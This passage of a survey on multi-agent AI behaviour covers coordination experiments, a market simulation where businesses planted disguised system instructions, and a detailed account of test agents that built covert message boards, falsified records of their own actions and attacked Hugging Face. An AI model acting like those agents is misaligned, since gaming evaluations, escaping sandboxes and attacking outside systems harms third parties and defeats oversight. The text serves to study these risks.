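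Giving the agents characters made them differ from one another in lasting ways, and the third prompt strengthened these differences. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. But they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, so this result shows alignment between agents rather than a pattern that needs all three. The prompts did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, but neither predicted success by itself.

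*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests like this before they call a behaviour emergent. The test is stricter than an impression that agents are cooperating, but its results depend on technical choices. On one of Riedl's main measures, only about 3.5% of groups passed individually, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. His evidence for synergy on that measure comes from pooling the groups. In a finer analysis, only the third prompt passed when he compared groups against simulated agents that don't coordinate. With a simpler correction for trends over time, only the third prompt failed.

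The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can change how agents coordinate, and weaker evidence that the groups were more than collections of individual agents. The third prompt asked for complementary behaviour, so the only thing that could emerge was which agents guessed high and which guessed low. Riedl didn't compare the groups with a single agent. The other models he tested also date from 2024 and 2025. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly alternated between too high and too low, and Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do.

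### Buyers and sellers

Unlike Riedl's agents, which shared a goal, agents in a market work for owners with different interests. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented and each with its own agent. The customers' agents search for a restaurant or contractor, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

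The researchers set the value of an order to the customer at twice the average price of its items if it meets every requirement, and at nothing otherwise. For example, a meal that costs $20 on average is worth $40 to the customer, who gains $22 by buying it for $18. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the customer loses the $18.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT‑4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents achieved nearly the highest possible total gain. With a more realistic search tool, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT‑4o, 44% with GPT‑5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

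Bansal and colleagues suspect that a strong preference for the first offer is part of the reason. Across models, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even GPT‑4.1, which compared offers most, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in one market. The researchers estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. That estimate doesn't measure how much better a later offer would have to be to win.

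The agents' instructions were to find the lowest price that met every requirement, not to take the first offer. A single agent would probably also take the first offer in any series, which suggests that the behaviour comes from training or from the program around the model. Emergent behaviour could appear later if businesses began competing on speed instead of price. The experiment couldn't show this because its agents didn't learn from earlier sales.

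Some businesses also tried to manipulate customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. With GPT‑4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, manipulative businesses received an average of less than one of three possible payments in most tests. With GPT‑4o and two smaller open models, the disguised instructions often sent every payment to the manipulative businesses. Resisting manipulation is evidently a different skill from comparing offers, because Sonnet 4.5, like some other models, always accepted the first offer in some tests.

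Newer models have replaced all of these, but later studies suggest that the order of options still matters. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, tries to measure a model's preferences only if the model first overcomes this effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards early options in AI shoppers. Neither study reruns the Microsoft market, so they don't show whether current agents would wait there for a second offer. In *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026), members of the Magentic team write that the key question is still when such markets are stable, competitive and good for the people who use them.

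## What have agents in the real world done together that nobody intended?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody set up this attack, whereas researchers had set up the conflict in which Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another's programs. The agents were taking a test, but they attacked a real company, so the records are evidence of what agents do in the real world.

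*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. They base their statements about what the agents believed or wanted on that reasoning.

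### Tasks that nobody could solve

The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. This was a mistake in the tasks, and the agents had no way to report it and move on.

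About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol. According to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), OpenAI had trained the models never to give up on a task and rewarded them only for capturing the flag.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the others. But all the sandboxes fetched software from the same internal store, and agents looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of one another there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the store to post a request for ideas. The agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task.

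Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. Roughly half shared information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and only about 5% were explicitly about coordination. These shares are approximate because the researchers sorted messages by patterns in the text.

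### Working for a judge that didn't exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer.

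The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a strict scorer that didn't exist. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to satisfy this imagined scorer rather than to deceive people. They had little chance to discover their mistake, because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others that the scorer was less strict than they thought.

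### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to assign work to other agents.

The successor sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those posted while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The successor was influential, but it never controlled the group the way an orchestrator controls its workers, because most assignments came from other agents and any agent could ignore them.

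Some experiments could crash the agent that ran them or make its own task unwinnable. The successor assigned long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. It went ahead after another agent argued that the volunteer had already spoiled its own chances and that the result could save "hundreds" of others.

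Another volunteer announced a risky test and said it would report back, but it never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, other agents posted increasingly worried messages, until one told everybody not to repeat the test. The volunteer's transcript ends just after the test.

Many of the agents that made these sacrifices thought they were giving up little. One with a very large budget agreed to end its run early after noting that its "own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one series of experiments dropped its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too great. But other agents shared discoveries that couldn't help them, including some made just before their runs ended, so the group seems to have relied on both generosity and self-interest.

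### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and equipment. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call off an activity. They called the agent responsible for a shared item its "owner".

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was allowed to change it. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, a teammate with a spare copy looked up how the group had handled an earlier case. It then announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody vetoed the plan before it ended. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

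In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Nobody did, so it went ahead. Elsewhere, an agent found that somebody had overwritten its files despite a HOLD, and in its reasoning it considered whether whoever did it was reckless or malicious. The board had no way to enforce any rule.

The agents also invented some conventions more than once. As the main list of messages grew unwieldy, one agent created a personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created its own, which did receive messages. Roughly eight hours after that, a newcomer inspired by another agent's mailbox made one that eventually received 124 entries. Mailboxes spread because they solved a problem, unlike the letters in the naming game, where any letter would have worked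 if everyone chose it.

On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages digitally to prove who had written them. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

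### How a research project became an attack

The attack grew out of the work on the scorer. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one agent gained a foothold there and posted about it on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got further, another agent confirmed the result, and hundreds switched to the attack from other projects.

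Agents divided the attack into "lanes" and specialised in them. One agent made a breakthrough that afternoon and soon became a main coordinator, which fits Pathways AI's observation that agents with useful information gained influence. By then, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

Of the 533 agents active on the board in this period, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues had AI programs classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

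| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Explore what was there | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Get the agent's own target program restarted | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer. This was research for the whole group, and agents often expected to share what they found, but only 21 expressed a wish to help others as such. An agent with an impossible task also had a selfish reason to want a trick that worked on every task.

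The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another continued but avoided actions that could disrupt Hugging Face's machines.

The board's rules could also restrain its members. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the message as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But the researchers found no agent that tried to alert a human. Three to six agents considered it, and some of them reasoned that it wasn't their job or that they had nobody to tell.

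Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and that OpenAI linked it to its own agents three days later.

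### Was it emergent?

The behaviour was plainly unintended, since nobody at OpenAI asked for a message board and the task instructions limited agents to the specified flaw. Whether it was also emergent depends on how much the agents' training contributed and on whether they would have done the same without contact with each other.

Training probably contributed a lot. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in some cases, though the investigators weren't allowed to look into this. An agent trained that way may treat a stranger's request on a message board much like a legitimate assignment. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust such requests that arrive outside approved channels, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*.

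Agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May, before this one appeared. Qubit reports that an alert on 27 June led engineers to the unusual traffic, but they let the runs continue. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the shared store, which erased the messages on the board then in use. New runs began on the evening of 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were communicating again. PHASEONE10841 then opened its board without knowing that other agents had started one hours earlier.

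Agents started boards separately so many times that these models were probably inclined to start one whenever they had difficult tasks and a place to leave messages. If agents earned rewards in training with the help of a board, training would have strengthened this tendency. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check whether that happened.

The agents' agreement to attack also looks less remarkable because nearly all of them ran on one model. An argument for joining that convinces one copy will probably convince the others, so the roughly 480 agents that joined did not make 480 independent decisions. But the shared model can't explain the timing. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after the others learned from one agent's message that the method worked.

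The researchers judge that the group reached results that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone, but no experiment has tested this. A comparison with agents that never found the board would help, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. However, the researchers' transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the board.

The agents were willing to cheat before they met, because they found one another by looking for ways to cheat. Their willingness to help probably came at least partly from training. Their organisation is the strongest case for emergence, because nobody had decided which agents would lead, what the lanes would be, or how mailboxes would work, and a lone agent would have had no use for any of them.

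### How reliable is the account?

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether similar incidents had happened. OpenAI also let the investigators quote only 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest.

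The records seem fairly complete. On the second visit, the available transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied more, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages from the board. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found a likely author for six more. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

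Interpreting the records was harder. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or parts of words, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol. They found that these agents were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make the attackers' coordination look more impressive than it was. GPT‑5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

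The scale of the incident and the main events are therefore well established. The motives in the table are less certain, because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The quotations show what individual agents wrote, but not how common those thoughts were.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

People outside OpenAI revealed a second case. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

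These agents were answering timed questions that required looking up facts online. They typically had several minutes for the first question, then a long break, then only about a minute for each follow-up. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to write to it and used the wiki to ask for answers and pool their results.

The first successful post dates from 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, when agents began to address one another directly. Methods could spread within minutes. On 20 June, an agent posted a way around one of its restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. Visits from addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. Von Arx and colleagues infer that the company had found the board and intervened.

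The researchers think these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the case strengthens the evidence that training or a shared setting makes such boards likely, since the two groups had different tasks and used different channels. We can learn less from it about why the agents acted as they did, because the researchers could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning. But most of the posts are public, so other people can check the findings without OpenAI's permission.

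### Moltbook

Both groups consisted of one company's agents working on similar tasks. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, brought together agents with many different owners. It works much like the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, while people read. Within days, the site became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion and denounced humanity.

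*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of the site's archive, concluded that people were behind most of these stories. Many of the agents ran on a program that wakes them at regular intervals, so they post in a steady rhythm unless a person interrupts it by telling them to post something. The study couldn't trace any of the viral episodes it examined to a clearly autonomous agent, although some accounts had posted too little to judge.

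This method may even underestimate human influence. An owner could write "you are the prophet of a new religion" into an agent's standing instructions and leave it alone, and the agent would still post on schedule. *Project Sid* had a similar problem, because its designers gave the Pastafarian priests their zeal.

Another study, *Molt Dynamics* (2026), searched the archive for roles and cooperation. Information spread from agent to agent, and a few items travelled much further than the rest. But the great majority of agents belonged to one large, undifferentiated group at the edge of the network, so the apparent roles mostly separated a small, busy core from everyone else. Agents that tried to solve a problem together rarely succeeded, and they did worse than comparable agents working alone.

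Moltbook had far more agents than OpenAI's board but was much less organised, probably because its agents had no common task. Most Moltbook posts gave readers nothing to test or finish. On OpenAI's board, one agent's discovery could be useful to hundreds of others, and many of them could try it within minutes.

People may also blame agents for events they didn't cause. In November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. The US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligent AI might be responsible, although he was almost certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

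### Swarm, tribe or colony?

OpenAI called the agents that attacked Hugging Face a "swarm", and some of them had used the word in their own reasoning. In the sense of agents that work together on a shared task, the word fits. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity specialists, describes swarms in similar terms in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*

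In the same article, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm to a hive of bees, which may be "better viewed as having one single mind". The comparison fits the July agents less well, because they haggled over who should take risks, ignored one another's holds, and in at least one case refused to take part.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, calls the agents a "tribe" and rejects the word "swarm". He argues that ants in a swarm and birds in a flock respond to their neighbours, without leaders or a shared plan. Human groups also copy useful habits, admire and imitate successful members, make sacrifices, and build institutions that outlast individuals. Morris sees all of this on the board, where the agents had commands such as HOLD and VETO, gave up runs for the group, and created signatures to prove their identity.

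Unlike "swarm" in its biological sense, the comparison with human evolution captures the fact that the agents followed precedents and that one passed its work to a successor. But Morris also claims that the agents went through the same steps as human evolution, in the same order, yet PHASEONE10841's handover, which belongs to his last stage, came only about ten hours after the board opened. The agents had also learned from human text, where vetoes, mailboxes and signatures are common, so they didn't have to invent these from nothing as early humans did. Morris thinks the behaviour arose spontaneously, but he doesn't consider that training may have encouraged it.

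*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) defines "unruly swarms" as populations whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even if each agent is made safe on its own. The agents don't need to share a goal. Bariach and Law compare such a swarm to a fleet in which 90 fishing boats turn back to protect whales, while ten carry on and return with the catch. The careful captains lose out, so fewer of them may turn back next time.

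The Hugging Face attack is an imperfect example because many of the agents were already trying to cheat before they met. Testing each agent alone on impossible tasks could have revealed that tendency, but not how the agents later organised. A clearer example would be a group whose members all behaved well when tested alone.

Giansiracusa (2026) uses the word "colonies" in *AI Colonies Are Coming*. Archer and Suhendra (2026) object to the popular description of such agents as "rogue" in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*.

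The difference between a "swarm" and a "tribe" matters in practice because a tribe might depend on its leaders, while a swarm in Morris's sense has no leaders whose removal would stop it. Activity on the board fell sharply after the main coordinators stopped on 12 July. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so we can't tell from this incident whether the others would have carried on without their leaders.

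## Can collective behaviour be predicted?

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack only after it had happened, but developers would like to predict what a population of agents will do. They can measure how one agent responds to others and calculate what a group of such agents would do, or they can simulate the whole population. Calculation has accurately predicted some results of laboratory experiments on agents, but only for very simple choices. Simulation can handle more complicated situations, but it is often hard to tell whether the results are right.

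### Two letters and no right answer

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) started from the responses of single agents. They gave ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families a choice between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. Each group of agents began evenly split between the two letters. A program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's current choice, and asked it to choose a letter. The answer replaced the agent's old choice, and the program picked another agent.

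The agents had no memory of earlier turns and got no reward for agreeing. The researchers labelled the two options with letters instead of words such as "yes" and "no", because the models strongly preferred "yes". They also randomly swapped the letters to cancel out any weaker preference for one of them.

In groups of 50, each agent had about ten turns. Claude 3 Opus and GPT‑4 Turbo agents all chose the same letter in each of 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT‑3.5 Turbo agents never did.

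### The majority force

To explain the difference, the researchers described the state of a group by its average opinion,

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents supporting the first and second options. An even split gives m = 0, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. They then recorded how often an agent chose the first option at each value of m. For nine of the ten models, the results roughly followed the formula

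P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly an agent follows the group's most popular choice. At β = 0, the agent chooses each option half the time, and at a very high β it almost always joins the majority. If β is 1.5 and 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. The next agent then chooses that option 65% of the time, so the 60% majority tends to grow.

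GPT‑3.5 Turbo was the exception, leaning slightly against small majorities. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says that every model "obeys the same mathematical law", which overstates the 2025 results.

Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. Their results show what a whole group should do. On average, a group stops changing when the share of agents choosing an option equals the share that already support it. This happens at an average opinion m* that satisfies

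m* = tanh(βm*).

If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m* = 0, so the group keeps fluctuating around an even split. If β is above 1, an even split becomes unstable and one side gains a majority.

Suppose β is 1.5 in a group of 50. The equation gives m* ≈ 0.86, so about 93% of the agents (46 or 47) support the same option. The group doesn't settle into full agreement, because each agent still picks the less popular option about 7% of the time. Even if all 50 briefly agreed by chance, each agent would have a 5% chance of switching at its next turn.

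Full agreement requires a majority force of about

β ≈ (ln N) / 2,

which is 1.96 for 50 agents. At that strength, an agent in a unanimous group breaks away about once in N turns. So there is typically only about one dissenter at a time, and the group soon reaches a moment with none. The formula also shows how quickly the possible size of a fully agreeing group grows with β:

| Majority force β | Average opinion m* | Share on the larger side | Largest group likely to agree fully |
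|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 83% | about 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | about 20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 98% | about 55 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 99.7% | about 400 |

### The critical group size

For most models, β falls as the group grows, while the β needed for full agreement rises. The two are equal at the critical group size. Above that size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with the number of agents, so full agreement becomes practically unattainable.

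De Marzo and colleagues put the critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT‑4o and 1,000 for GPT‑4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. In a separate demonstration, they started with 150 Llama 3 70B agents. When a group failed to agree in time, they split it by which letter each agent supported. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

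The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers compare this size with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many people can form a stable group without formal rules, which they put at about 200. The comparison is loose because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read a list of letters.

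The individual critical sizes are uncertain. The agreement time for 1,000 GPT‑4 Turbo agents comes from a single run, and Llama 3 70B's response curve was very different under two of five prompt wordings. Newer models have since replaced all ten. β also changes with group size, so a developer can't use one measurement for every group. But measuring it again for a larger group only requires showing one agent a longer list, which takes much less computation than running the larger population.

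The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. De Marzo told Dolan (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026) that the task had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". He expects goals or rewards to make coordination easier, but the experiment didn't test this, or whether agents can divide up work or infer what others intend.

### Can the agents count?

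The majority force weakens in larger groups, perhaps because agents lose track of which option is ahead as the list gets longer, or perhaps because they see the majority but follow it less.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the first explanation by asking models to name the more common letter in a sequence. With 501 letters and a nearly even split, GPT‑3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT‑4o 76%. Yet GPT‑3.5 Turbo couldn't follow the majority even in groups of 20. Accuracy didn't fall sharply as sequences grew longer. The researchers concluded that the weakening came from the social wording of the prompt and not just poor counting.

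In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, the independent researcher Igor Itkin instead calls the critical size a limit of perception. He measured β for six models, most of them newer, using the same prompt. The models always recognised a 75% majority, however long the list, but some missed small majorities more often as the list grew. When he added the exact totals to the prompt, GPT‑4o's majority force stopped falling, and the critical size disappeared.

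These findings are less contradictory than they seem. GPT‑4o also did well in Itkin's test when he asked only which opinion was more common. It may be able to count the opinions in the list when asked to, but not do so reliably when asked only for its own opinion. The totals could also have encouraged it to follow the majority. Itkin can't rule this out, because he didn't separately test the effect of drawing attention to them. Either way, his result suggests that the critical size depends on both the model and how a program presents the group's choices.

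Itkin reports no critical size for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM‑5.2 or DeepSeek, but he uses a looser standard. He counts a group as agreeing whenever β is above 1, which guarantees a lasting majority but not full agreement. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9 at every size he tested. By the stricter threshold of (ln N)/2, full agreement among DeepSeek agents would become unlikely in groups larger than about 45, although about 97% of a larger group would still choose the same option. The looser standard partly explains why his critical size for GPT‑4o is about 900 instead of 80. He also warns that his method probably overestimates β in small groups.

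### Larger groups can be easier to predict

Size has a different effect in the naming game, where two agents at a time try to choose the same word. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, gave the agents two words to choose from and let them remember their last five games. Each game has four possible outcomes, so an agent can have

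1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different memories, counting those with fewer than five games. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word with each memory. They could then simulate any number of agents by looking up these probabilities, without calling the model again. The results closely matched those of groups that did call the model for every choice.

For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and let P_k(i, j) be the chance that an agent with memory i will have memory k after playing one with memory j. Then

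dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents whose memory k changes when they play, and the second counts those that have memory k afterwards. The solution shows which word, if any, the population will settle on.

In one test, GPT‑4o agents chose between "White" and "African". A single agent had no initial preference, but 60% of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically every group of 1,000. A few early matches can decide the outcome by chance in a small group, but in a large one these accidents cancel out and a slight bias in how agents respond to past games determines the result.

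The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words the agents chose from. Results from small groups can therefore be misleading about larger ones. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", so testing five agents would have given the wrong prediction for six.

However, large Llama populations often failed to settle with two of the eleven word pairs. The equation explains this for one of the pairs, where agreement on either word is unstable and the population drifts back to a mixture.

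Apart from the two Llama exceptions, these groups had no upper size limit like the one in the letter experiment. This fits Itkin's explanation, since an agent in the naming game reads about only five games however large the population, while an agent choosing a letter must read everyone's choice. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because agents in the naming game also had memories and earned points for matching.

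Flint and colleagues repeated the game with agents that exchanged short reasons for their choices, and larger groups were again more predictable. But within each population, all the agents used the same model and any agent could meet any other. Real populations may include several models, and each agent may meet only some of the others.

### Agreeing on a bad choice

Agents that follow the majority can stay with an option they would otherwise reject. De Marzo warns that "individually aligned agents" can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". He compares them to people who make sensible decisions alone but agree as a group to something none of them would have chosen, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

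De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested this with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political. Agents can prefer one opinion to another, so the formula has an extra number, h, for this bias:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

An agent is equally likely to choose either opinion when m = −h. If h is 0.43, this happens when about 72% of the group supports the opinion the agent likes less. A group can stay on the less-liked opinion if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

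√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.14 when β is 1.5 and 0.43 when β is 3, so a stronger majority force can hold a group in place against a stronger bias.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always ended up agreeing on gender self-identification. When 90% of agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the agents always ended up supporting renewable energy, even when most of them started with fossil fuels.

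The researchers then started groups with 95% of agents holding the less-liked opinion, using 20 pairs of opinions for each model. The formula correctly identified the pairs on which groups stayed stuck there and the pairs on which they returned to their preferred opinion. This is good evidence that measurements of one agent can predict a group's choice in this setting. The conditions for getting stuck held for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Google's Gemini and 30% with OpenAI's GPT‑5 Mini.

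These percentages don't show how often groups would adopt harmful opinions, because the paper calls a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, and a few of the opinion pairs were harmless, such as pizza and pasta. A group can get stuck on the less-liked opinion only if a majority holds it at the start. A minority of agents that never change their choice can create such a majority, which may last after they leave.

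Conformity can also affect answers to questions that have a right answer. Dolan describes another preprint from the same group, based on a classic psychology experiment in which people judge the length of lines. The models always answered correctly when alone, but began giving wrong answers when told that other participants had given them. They were more likely to follow "scientists" or "judges" than "kids" or "chatbots".

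### A society on a laptop

Itkin extends the single-agent approach to more complicated populations by using surrogates, simple formulas that imitate a language model's decisions. The 3,000 decisions used to fit one surrogate cost $0.44. The method works best when each agent's next decision can be predicted almost entirely from the population's average. Whether this is possible depends on what the agents can see.

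If every agent sees the same inflation rate, only random differences between agents remain, and these cancel out as the population grows. With N agents, the error is proportional to 1/√N, so going from 100 agents to 10,000 makes it ten times smaller. If each community sees different information, its members make the same mistakes, and adding more members doesn't cancel these out. On a social network, the method should therefore work better when all users see one ranking of posts than when each community has its own feed. If agents respond only to their neighbours, the simulation must also include who is connected to whom.

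Itkin tested these ideas on a simulated economy whose agents used DeepSeek to decide how much to spend and whether to work. Some agents received slightly inaccurate information. All five of his predictions about spending held, but two of the five about work failed. He had expected individual mistakes to average out as he added agents, but the error stayed at about 0.018.

The predictions failed because the agents' response to the economy was curved. Suppose an agent works 90% of the time when it reads the economy correctly, 95% when it is a little too optimistic, and 70% when it is equally too pessimistic. If half the population makes each mistake, the average is 82.5% instead of 90%, even though the mistakes average to zero. Itkin found this explanation only after the failure, but the curve he had already fitted gave the right size for the error.

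Itkin repeated the test on 13 sets of decisions from models made by five companies. The main predictions held for 12 sets and failed for one from GPT‑4o mini, the smallest model. Individual mistakes averaged out for some models but not for others. He says he registered the predictions beforehand, but he saved each one to his own repository together with its result, so outsiders can't check which came first.

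The method also failed to reproduce the extreme price changes in TwinMarket, the simulated Shanghai stock market. Itkin's simplified traders followed trends and one another, but returns stayed close to a bell curve until he increased how strongly their orders moved prices. Measuring only the traders wasn't enough to predict the outcome, which also depended on the market.

In another case, he simulated how the party invitation spread through Park and colleagues' town, where 13 of the 25 agents had heard about it. In his simulation, the invitation reached between 7 and 19 agents, depending on how many acquaintances he gave each one. The results were around 13 when he chose a realistic number of acquaintances, but he had no record of the town's actual friendships to check his choice against.

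### When a simulation looks right

Simulating every agent in full avoids the need for a simple formula. But when the agents stand for people, unrealistic behaviour can still produce a realistic result. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations of this kind and found that researchers had done little to validate them. Many studies relied on people's impressions of whether the agents were believable. Even the most rigorous studies didn't adequately show operational validity, meaning that a simulation's results are accurate enough for its intended purpose. The version published in 2026 is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

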